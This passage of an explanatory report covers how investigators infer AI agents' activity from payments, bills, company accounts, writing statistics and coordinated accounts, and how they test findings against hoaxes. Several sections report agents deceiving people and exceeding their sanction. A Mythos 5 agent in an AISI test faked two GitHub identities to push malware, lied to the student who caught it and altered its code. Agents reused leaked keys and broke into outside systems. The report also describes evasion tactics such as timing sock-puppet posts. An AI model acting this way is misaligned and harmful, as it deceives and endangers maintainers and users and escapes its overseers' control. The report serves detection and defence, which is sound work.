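Hodge's looser test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. His stricter test also requires activity over several months and either a listing in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. He acknowledges that an agent that buys one service repeatedly would look like a script. The opposite mistake is possible too. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices in 52 days, all to the same address. Its varied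 prices fit the looser test, yet a simple program paying by the amount of data it used would produce them too. (Hodge's earlier filters may have removed these payments, if they counted as a bulk flow from a single payer.)

A strong daily rhythm in payments suggests that people's needs are driving them, because people sleep. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, with 0 meaning no variation. The typical score was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for wallets making fictitious payments. An agent that answers its users' questions would also be quiet at night, so the rhythm can't show whether a person or an AI chose what to buy.

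A seller could learn more by comparing payments with its server log. It might return an unexpected error, or offer the same data for less at another address, and see how the buyer reacts. If agents adapt sensibly 60% of the time and fixed scripts 5% of the time, a sensible adaptation is 12 times as likely from an agent as from a script. Response time could then help rule out a person, as it did on Palisade's decoys.

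To show that a person agreed to a purchase, an investigator needs a record of the approval. Google's AP2 can be used to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Registers of agents are less useful, because registration is voluntary and nobody verifies ownership claims. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* can match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses, about 1.5%, to a named agent.

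### When someone else gets the bill

An agent that uses stolen credentials leaves no payment record of its own, because the charge goes to the account's owner, who may notice only when the bill arrives. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

A sudden increase in a bill can also have innocent explanations, such as a forgotten server or the customer's own program stuck in a loop. The provider's usage records may show which key was used, when, and from what address. If the customer switches off its own programs and requests under the key continue from unfamiliar addresses, a loop can't be the cause. That still doesn't show that the thief is an AI agent, because attackers also resell stolen access to people.

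Small thefts are much harder to notice. Suppose a company's monthly bill averages $10,000 and normally varies by about $500 either way. If an agent added $150 a month, the increase would be too small to distinguish from that variation. An agent that did this to 100 companies could take $15,000 a month without any of them noticing from the total.

An agent's use of someone else's credentials doesn't always cost the owner money. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the agents that queried FBI crime data got their access keys by searching the web for exposed ones. One key was on an obscure page of the code-sharing site GitHub. The statistics were free, so there was probably no bill that could have revealed the agents' activity.

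### What company accounts reveal

The accounts of an AI developer's investors and suppliers can reveal spending that the developer keeps private. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, so outsiders could estimate OpenAI's loss for the quarter:

$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 = about $11.5 billion

The estimate depends on the figures used. Microsoft's $3.1 billion was after tax, and its stake was 32.5% until a restructuring that month. Dividing the pre-tax figure of $4.1 billion by 32.5% gives $12.6 billion. Neither result is the amount OpenAI spent, because a loss is expenses minus revenue and can include non-cash changes in the value of investors' rights.

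Suppliers' revenue can be more specific. In June 2025 Oracle, which rents out data centres, told investors about a contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. It didn't name the customer, but few companies could commit to spending that much, and The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that it was OpenAI. At $3 an hour for one H100, $30 billion would rent about 1.1 million of them around the clock for a year, and at $2 an hour it would rent 1.7 million. The contract covered future years, so it can't be used to estimate how much computing OpenAI was using in 2025.

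Capital spending is harder to connect with one developer. A company that rents its computers may report little capital spending, because the owner of the data centre buys the equipment. A large cloud company's total may also include offices, warehouses and chips for many customers. Chip sales are also hard to trace to one developer. Nvidia reported that two unnamed customers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025, but its direct customers include manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell them on.

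Accounts are also far too coarse to show what particular agents did. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each cost $100 to run, the total would be $70,000, or roughly 74 seconds of spending under a $30 billion annual contract.

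## Inferring AI activity from its effects

An outsider who can't see an agent's payments or server logs may still be able to see what it changed. But most things change anyway, with or without AI. An investigator therefore estimates what would have happened without the suspected activity, which researchers call the counterfactual, and subtracts it from what did happen:

effect = what happened − what would have happened anyway

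The investigator then checks whether anything else could explain the difference. Montzka's group worked this way when it compared the actual fall in CFC-11 with the fall it expected, as did Martinez when he compared reported growth with night lights. For AI, the usual baseline is the period before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of excess vocabulary from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They downloaded 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each of 26,657 words, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it.

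They projected each word's share for 2024 from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because some authors were already using ChatGPT by then:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × rise from 2021 to 2022

If 2.0% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022, the expected share for 2024 is 2.3%. If the real share was 5%, the excess is 2.7 percentage points. When a word became rarer between 2021 and 2022, the researchers counted the change as zero, which kept their estimates of the excess low.

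"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points above the projection. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one point. The pandemic produced some larger gaps, but for words that describe a subject, like "coronavirus" and "lockdown". Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. A new disease or research trend would not explain why authors in so many fields suddenly began using "crucial" more often.

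The gap for "potential" suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through a language model. The true share is probably higher, because the gap misses AI-edited abstracts that don't contain the word and those that would have contained it anyway. To catch more of them, the researchers counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a set of ten common words, including "across" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The two sets have no words in common, so the similar results suggest that the choice of words made little difference. But both results rely on the same two baseline years, so their similarity doesn't show that the projection was right.

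Kobak and colleagues say their analysis can't identify which individual abstracts were AI-edited, but some words are much more informative than others. If "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it are part of the excess. Few abstracts contain the word, though, and some researchers who used it may have picked it up from reading AI-edited papers.

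### From 13.5% to 89%

Two of the same researchers have since found a tighter lower bound. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain it with the word "these". In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in a large open-access collection contained it, compared with an expected 33%. Even if language models put "these" into every abstract they edit, they can raise the total only by adding it to the 67% that would not have had it. The 17-point gap therefore implies

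minimum AI share = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25%

If models use the word less often than that, the AI share must be higher. The researchers then looked for sets of words so typical of AI editing that nearly every AI-edited paper would contain at least one. The lower bound from such a set is close to the true share, so they treat it as an estimate.

| Text with signs of AI assistance | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
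|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 21% | 36% | 40% |

A full paper counts if its authors used AI on any part of it, so the 89% does not mean that AI wrote most of the text. The figure for random passages is a better guide to how much AI wrote. The figures also don't distinguish an author who asked a chatbot to correct grammar from one who had an agent write the whole paper.

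The weakest part of the estimate is the projection of how people would write without AI. Some people have started using words typical of AI text themselves, and there is evidence of this in speech. Others now avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger but believe both are smaller than that of direct editing. They tested their method on simulated papers and got within two points of the right answer, but the simulation assumed that they knew the human word frequencies.

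A small error in that assumption can change the estimate a lot. For one set of words, 83% of full papers contained at least one in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. If 83% of papers would still have contained one in 2025 without AI editing, the AI share is 12 ÷ 17, or about 71%. If people had picked up the words themselves and 90% of papers would have contained one without AI editing, the share is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The published standard error of three points for the 89% figure doesn't account for this possibility.

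Surveys are a useful check because they don't depend on vocabulary. In a mid-2025 survey, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing, close to the 77% estimated for full papers that year. Other methods agree less well. Two teams compared computer science abstracts from early 2024 with text they had asked language models to produce, and one estimated the AI share at 35% and the other at 18%.

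### Detectors, code and bug reports

Detection software judges one text at a time, so researchers can measure its errors on texts whose origin they know. *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts* tests three detectors on 100 abstracts written before modern AI tools existed and 100 written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each detector caught more than 95% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others. But with only 100 human abstracts in the test, a detector that wrongly flagged one of them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 5%.

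An investigator who wants a total can correct for such errors:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI texts caught − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and flags 12% of a collection. The AI share is 11.7% if the false positive rate is 1%, but 7.8% if it is 5%. The false positive rate can be far higher on unfamiliar kinds of writing. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them.

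Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors were adding to GitHub by the end of 2024. Given one AI-written and one human-written function, their classifier correctly identified the AI-written one about 96% of the time. But they trained it on AI-written code from models they had chosen, so it may do worse on code from newer models.

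AI's share of bug reports is harder to measure because nobody knows which ones AI wrote. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to below 5%, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. AI probably explains much of the fall, but rewards also attract careless reports from people. Counting bad reports also misses any good reports that agents write.

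### A conference whose submissions doubled

A second change can make a before-and-after comparison unreliable, as with submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Earlier editions drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. That is 865 more than a baseline of 800, and the excess makes up 52% of the total. AI is an obvious possible cause, and the organisers say it has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

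But the organisers had also changed the rules. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that they limited each author to five submissions, required a video of an author explaining the work, made submissions public under the authors' names and allowed AI use. The limit and the video should have reduced the number of papers. Making submissions public could have discouraged people with weak papers or attracted people who wanted to show they had a result first. AI could therefore account for more than 865 extra papers or for many fewer.

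A similar conference that had kept its old rules would be a better baseline. If its submissions had risen by 60% over the same period, STOC would probably have received about 1,280 without the new rules, leaving a difference of about 385 that could be attributed to them. Even this comparison would be unreliable if authors had moved their papers from one conference to the other.

The excess counts only additional papers, so it measures something different from what the vocabulary studies measure. Many of the 800 papers that people would have submitted anyway may also have involved AI.

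### One operator behind many accounts

Totals don't reveal who is responsible. To find a single operator, investigators look for accounts that are more alike than independent people would be.

Near-identical text is the easiest sign to find. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found that someone had produced about 1.3 million of them from a single template by swapping synonyms. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. But identical wording doesn't always mean fraud, because campaign groups often give real supporters a letter to send.

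Shared errors are usually better evidence of a link between people than shared facts, since people can learn a fact from many places but rarely make the same mistake independently. Language models weaken this evidence because two strangers who ask the same model similar questions can make the same mistake. When Joseph Spracklen and colleagues repeated requests that had led code-writing models to recommend nonexistent software packages, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repeats.

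Simultaneous actions are informative if they keep happening. If two unconnected accounts each post 20 times a day at random, they will post within ten seconds of each other about once every 11 days. Ten such matches in one day need an explanation other than chance, though it could still be innocent, such as breaking news or tasks scheduled on the hour. An outage at a model provider could also stop thousands of unrelated agents at the same moment.

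| What the accounts share | Expected from one operator? | Expected from separate users of one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Style and favourite phrases | Often | Yes |
| An invented fact or package name | Often | Yes, if they asked similar questions |
| A sudden stop | Often | Yes, during an outage |
| Support for the same obscure request | Often | Rarely |
| A private task, malicious server or stolen key | Often | Hardly ever |

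The best evidence is therefore something the model could not have supplied. On DseWiki, for example, agents with thousands of different names were working on the same kind of timed quizzes.

A model can also write in a different voice for each account, so differences in style are weak evidence that accounts are independent. *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* recommends looking instead for an unusual number of new accounts that support one disputed request. This is sensible but less useful when there are only two accounts.

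### The attack on myNetwork

In July 2026 an AI agent used two false identities to try to get malicious code into a real program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, found a developer on GitHub whose email domain matched one in the test system's records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's network scanner, myNetwork, would get it into the target system, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

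The maintainer first saw an ordinary pull request (a proposed code change) in which an account called miraholt31 claimed to fix a crash. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to improve his CV, read the code and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. Reuters (2026) reports that miraholt31 denied this and that a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, agreed that the code was clean. The agent had also altered the code after Demir's warning, so later visitors to the page could have seen a less suspicious version.

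Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, a chatbot from the company that made the attacking model, to help him assess it. Both checks supported his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change. Testing the code carried some risk, because the agent briefly had access to the tester's isolated environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report described by Willison (2026).

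AISI found out separately. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the agents within an hour. The agent argued with Demir when he raised the alarm, so it was still running, and an outsider had recognised the attack before AISI stopped it.

Demir was right that the code was malicious, but he thought he was dealing with a person "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. Nothing on the page ruled out a human attacker, since people had used the same trick before. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, to accept help. A contributor called Jia Tan gained his trust and in 2024 added a backdoor to xz.

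The maintainer could have found some evidence that one operator ran both accounts, since GitHub shows when each account was created and both were at most a few days old. But the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning quoted by Willison. It also used Tor and other proxies to help set up false accounts, which would have made it harder for GitHub to find a shared source address.

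AISI reviewed all 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders had seen only part of this activity. For example, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

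### Why effects often come too late

Demir could stop the attack because projects on GitHub usually review a change before they accept it, so others could see the malicious code while it was still a proposal. Without such a delay, the first visible effect may be the harm. If 200 people a day install an infected program and nobody traces the damage to it for three days, 600 people will have installed it.

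In a separate test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. According to Forkast, 15 real systems downloaded it, one of them a security company's scanner. The secret code in xz was also in released versions before anyone noticed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He was careful and had a clear baseline for a single machine, but he was also lucky that most widely used systems had not yet adopted those versions.

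Statistical evidence takes even longer because researchers must wait for enough cases to distinguish a change from ordinary variation. Holzwarth and colleagues published their figure for December 2025 in August 2026. Journals can still use a figure that old to help write a policy, but it comes far too late to stop an agent that finishes its work in an afternoon.

Even operators can take months to find an incident if nobody was watching at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three cases in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search had missed some tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth break-in, from January, among the missed tests.

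## Testing a finding against decoys, hoaxes and innocent explanations

An outsider who notices an ongoing attack has good reason to publish quickly, but someone may have staged the evidence or hidden part of it, or people with nothing to hide may have produced it by accident. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should ask what the evidence would look like if someone had staged it, who gains if people believe it, which clues would have been hard to fake, and whether the sources share an origin.

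### Four checks before an accusation

A forger usually supplies what people expect to see and may get less obvious details wrong. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry released satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers within range of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 on the day a missile destroyed it. As Puccioni and Ashdown recount, Bellingcat concluded that the images were from before that day and that someone had altered them digitally. The dating is the better argument, because anyone could compare the ground in the images with commercial pictures of the same places. Some image-forensics specialists disputed the test for digital alteration.

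Knowing who benefits from a claim helps to judge how likely a forgery is, but it can't show that the claim is false, since people also benefit from true claims. The exiles who made the doubtful allegation about Matiran were just as hostile to Iran's government when they exposed Natanz, and that claim was true.

If a clue is cheap to fake, it can't prove much. It may point to an innocent party by coincidence or because someone planted it, so

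likelihood ratio = chance that the suspect would leave the clue ÷ (chance of a coincidence + chance that someone planted it)

where both chances in the brackets assume that the suspect is innocent. Suppose that 10% of a hacking group's programs contain a certain mark, and that an unrelated program has it by accident once in 10,000 times. The likelihood ratio seems to be 1,000. If there is also a 2% chance that another attacker would plant the mark, the ratio falls to about 5.

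| Clue | What a forger would have to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A name or favourite phrase | Type it | Almost nothing |
| A source address in a certain country | Rent a computer there | A few dollars |
| A label inside a program file | Copy it from another program | A little skilled work |
| A valid digital signature | Steal the secret key | High, if the owner protects the key |
| A building in several companies' satellite images | Put up something that looks like it | High |
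| Seismic waves from a 100-kiloton explosion | Set off a similar explosion | Prohibitive |

The last check is to trace each source back to its origin, because a dozen news stories can all come from a single screenshot. Analysts failed to do this with Curveball.

### How India hid its 1998 nuclear tests

In December 1995 American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador showed the Indian government some of the images and demanded that it stop. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), India suspended the preparations but had also learned which signs the analysts looked for.

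On 11 May 1998 India set off three nuclear devices at the same site, and the United States had no warning. Crews had worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and local plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site, so that in satellite images they would look like soldiers maintaining the range.

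Outsiders could work out much of the satellites' timetable. That month the Federation of American Scientists (1998) published a calculation of American satellite passes over Pokhran, which showed long gaps between them. One pass on 6 May lasted about 16 minutes. The Federation also raised the possibility that satellites that had disappeared from view were filling the gaps, so the real gaps may have been shorter. Geospatial World reports that satellites photographed the site only once every six to 24 hours.

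India also prepared a decoy at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast more than a thousand miles away. It was preparing to test the Trishul, a small air-defence missile, but brought in extra equipment to make this look like a test of the Agni, a ballistic missile that interested the Americans much more. Clark cites reports that American satellites concentrated on Chandipur and hardly covered Pokhran.

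The decoy probably mattered less than that account suggests, because the satellites did photograph Pokhran. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that recent images had shown nothing unusual, so no India analysts were on alert when the first clear signs appeared late on the Sunday night before the tests. Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning but that nobody analysed them in time. An official review led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that the agencies collected far more images than they could examine.

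The review also blamed the analysts' assumptions. India's new governing party had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". But analysts tend to dismiss actions that seem irrational to them, according to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998). India therefore deceived people who already doubted that it would test.

Analysts should have given much less weight after 1995 to satellite images that showed nothing unusual. Suppose that satellites had an 80% chance of revealing test preparations before India saw the pictures in 1995 and a 20% chance afterwards. An analyst who thought a test was 50% likely and then saw nothing unusual should have lowered that estimate to 17% in the first case but only to 44% in the second.

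Clark sensibly recommends suspecting deception when an opponent knows how you are watching it. He also recommends that whenever a government gives an assurance, as Indian diplomats did before the tests, analysts look for evidence of the opposite. Searching for that reason is harmless, but the assurance is hardly evidence of a planned test, because a country with no plans to test would give it too.

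### The planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Security companies soon noticed similarities to the work of Chinese hackers and of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Recorded Future warned in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* that this mixture of similarities might be a sign of a false flag, an attempt to make an attack look like someone else's work.

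The best clue in Olympic Destroyer pointed to Lazarus. Its file-wiping component had a Rich header identical to that of an earlier Lazarus program. A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to each program they build, listing the tools used and how many parts each one contributed.

Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. They reported on Securelist, the company's research site, that the header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998. But the program contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, its header was completely different. Someone had therefore copied the Lazarus header into the file.

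A second copy of the malware supported this. Its timestamp gave a build time of 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, after the main damage at about 9:00. It lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down, and its Rich header looked genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. A timestamp is easy to forge too, but someone in France uploaded this copy to a malware-scanning service the same day, so the attackers can't have built it much later than 10:42.

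Kaspersky had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February but did not announce it because it seemed "too good to be true". That caution was sensible, but it took a comparison of the header with the startup code to expose the fake. A forger can copy a header in a moment, but making the whole program fit it would have meant rebuilding it with 20-year-old tools.

Showing that the header was fake did not reveal who had planted it. Lazarus could even have planted a clumsy copy of its own header to make itself look framed, so the header should not count for or against Lazarus. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution an open question. The attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used, but both had many other customers.

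In October 2020 the British government blamed Russia for the Olympic Destroyer attack, in a statement cited by CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, and the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The officers belonged to a different GRU unit from the one usually linked to Sofacy, so the similarity to Sofacy had correctly pointed to the GRU but not to the unit responsible.

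### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and take human activity for an AI agent's. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, was supposed to let AI agents post while people only watched. Within days, posts about machine consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism spread across social media as examples of what agents do when left alone. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes an agent that claimed to have built a private platform for other agents, though the platform seemed to be empty.

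In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no way to check that a poster was an AI, and a person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple request. Until Moltbook fixed the problem, outsiders could also take over any account and rewrite existing posts, so even a real agent's account might have contained a person's words.

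MIT Technology Review found that people had written many of the most popular posts on Moltbook, including one that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had shared (Business Today, *Moltbook hype unravels*, 2026). *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the magazine's verdict that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". That is a fair description of agents whose owners told them what to post, but others ran on a schedule and chose which discussions to join.

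Asking who stood to gain would have raised doubts about Moltbook early. It had a huge audience, and the price of a related cryptocurrency had risen by 1,800%, so people had reasons to write something sensational. Hardly anyone was watching DseWiki, so a hoaxer would have had little to gain there.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate people from agents by timing. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li expected posts to become irregular when a person stepped in, and measured this for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

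irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%). The rest were unclear.

These percentages are unreliable because Li had no accounts known to be human or autonomous to test the method on. An agent can also post irregularly without human involvement. If it posted every four hours but missed two days while its owner's laptop was off, it would score about 1.5 over 21 gaps between posts. Moltbook also went offline during the study, and Li treats the outage as a natural experiment. The paper reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that agents on a schedule did.

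Li also traced six popular themes to the first accounts that posted about them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. But only four had a usable timing score. If the themes had started in random accounts, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.847^4) that none of the four was in the autonomous group. The evidence that people wrote particular famous posts is therefore stronger than Li's evidence about Moltbook as a whole.

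Agents on Moltbook often referred to their owners as "my human", which *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) treats as distinctive of the way agents talk. Li found a simple innocent explanation in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". The agents did not need to develop a shared culture to start using the same phrase.

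In February 2026 Moltbook introduced a puzzle that an AI can solve much faster than a person. Passing it shows that someone had access to an AI, but not that the AI decided what to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's checks and ran large spam campaigns.

### When the clues become public

Axios reports that after the DseWiki findings came out, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search other sites for the agents' odd names and the phrases they often used. This is a good way to find candidates, but each match became weaker evidence once the phrases were public, because hoaxers could copy them, or other people's agents could after reading the news.

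Suppose agents from the original group use a certain phrase on 30% of the sites they visit, and it appears on 0.1% of other sites. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 300. If copying and quotation raise the 0.1% to 10%, the ratio falls to 3.

Researchers can limit this damage by keeping a few distinctive clues private and checking new finds against them. They can publish a hash of the list, a short code calculated from its text, to prove later that they chose the clues in advance. The code won't reveal the list if its contents are hard to guess, and readers can recalculate the code once the list is published. A reliable archive copy of a find from before the report also rules out copying from the report.

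### Whether observers or hiders have the advantage

People who expect observers to win cite the falling cost of sensors. According to Puccioni and Ashdown, companies operated five high-resolution imaging satellites in 2010 and nearly 50 in 2019. An actor also has to hide many kinds of trace at once. If each of five independent traces has a 30% chance of exposing an activity, the chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Concealment can also attract attention, as the domes over China's missile silos did.

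Sceptics reply that the known cases are only those that somebody found. Outsiders who exposed ten secret programmes would have a success rate of 83% if two others stayed hidden but 10% if 90 did, and the list of known cases would be the same. A better measure would use events that become known whether or not anyone saw them coming. Nuclear tests come close, because the explosion is hard to hide. Declassified documents collected in Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) show that American intelligence detected India's test preparations in 1995 but gave no warning of the tests in 1974 or 1998. Three cases are far too few to give a rate, and there are many more satellites now, but this record is much less flattering than a list of successes.

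The sceptics' other argument is that actors adapt. India did so after 1995, North Korea tried to hide its reactor's cooling line after news reports about it, and the spammers on Moltbook got past the new checks. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that "attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible", according to The Japan Times (2018). But he was presenting research that had just exposed a false flag, so adaptation does not always work. Whether it works also depends on the trace. India could hide its cables from satellites, but seismic stations still recorded the explosions.

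Automated image analysis could help with the backlog that Jeremiah found, but it gives anyone hiding activity something new to deceive. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) covers threats of this kind to satellite analysis. In a 2022 experiment, Andrew Du and colleagues put patterns designed to fool software on and around cars, which made the software much worse at detecting the cars in aerial images. A person would probably have noticed both the cars and the strange patterns, so the danger is greatest when software decides which images people see. The experiment shows that this kind of deception is possible, but not how often anyone has used it to hide a real military site.

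### Whom to tell, and what to say

The first people to tell are usually those who can stop the harm. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site had fixed the last of the problems by 01:00. Wiz published its findings only after that. It found more holes while the fixes were under way, and attackers could have used them if it had published at once.

When a finding involves an AI agent, investigators should usually tell the owner of the affected website before the suspected operator. The operator needs times, addresses and account names to check the accusation against its own records. Investigators should save dated copies of the evidence before contacting anyone who might delete it.

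Telling the authorities first does not always solve the problem. In March 2011, an analyst at Jane's, a defence publisher, saw in satellite images that damage at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant was worse than the government had admitted. Jane's had to decide quickly whether publishing the images might cause panic during the evacuation. The public needed to know, and the government was the obvious body to consult, but it had understated the damage.

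Investigators also have to decide how much evidence to reveal. The images that persuaded India to call off a nuclear test in 1995 helped it hide its preparations three years later. But if investigators publish only their conclusion, nobody can check it. As with leaked documents, one compromise is to show everything to an independent expert and publish enough for others to test the main claim. Intelligence agencies normally require a second person to check an image analysis before releasing it. Puccioni and Ashdown note that open-source groups often lack trained reviewers, and that competition between groups can hinder review.

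In the published version, investigators should give a separate confidence level for each of the four attribution questions. They should say whether each level assumes that the previous answers are right, and whether it allows for planted clues.

How sure they should be before naming someone depends on the harm a mistake would do:

minimum confidence = harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

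If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, investigators should be at least 90% sure who was responsible before accusing anyone. If they are less sure, they can still publish what happened and leave out the name.

A wrong finding can do severe harm, especially to a private person. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users studied photographs and wrongly suggested that a missing student was one of the bombers. His family received hostile calls and messages that night. The police identified the real suspects the next morning. The student was later found dead and had probably died before the bombing.
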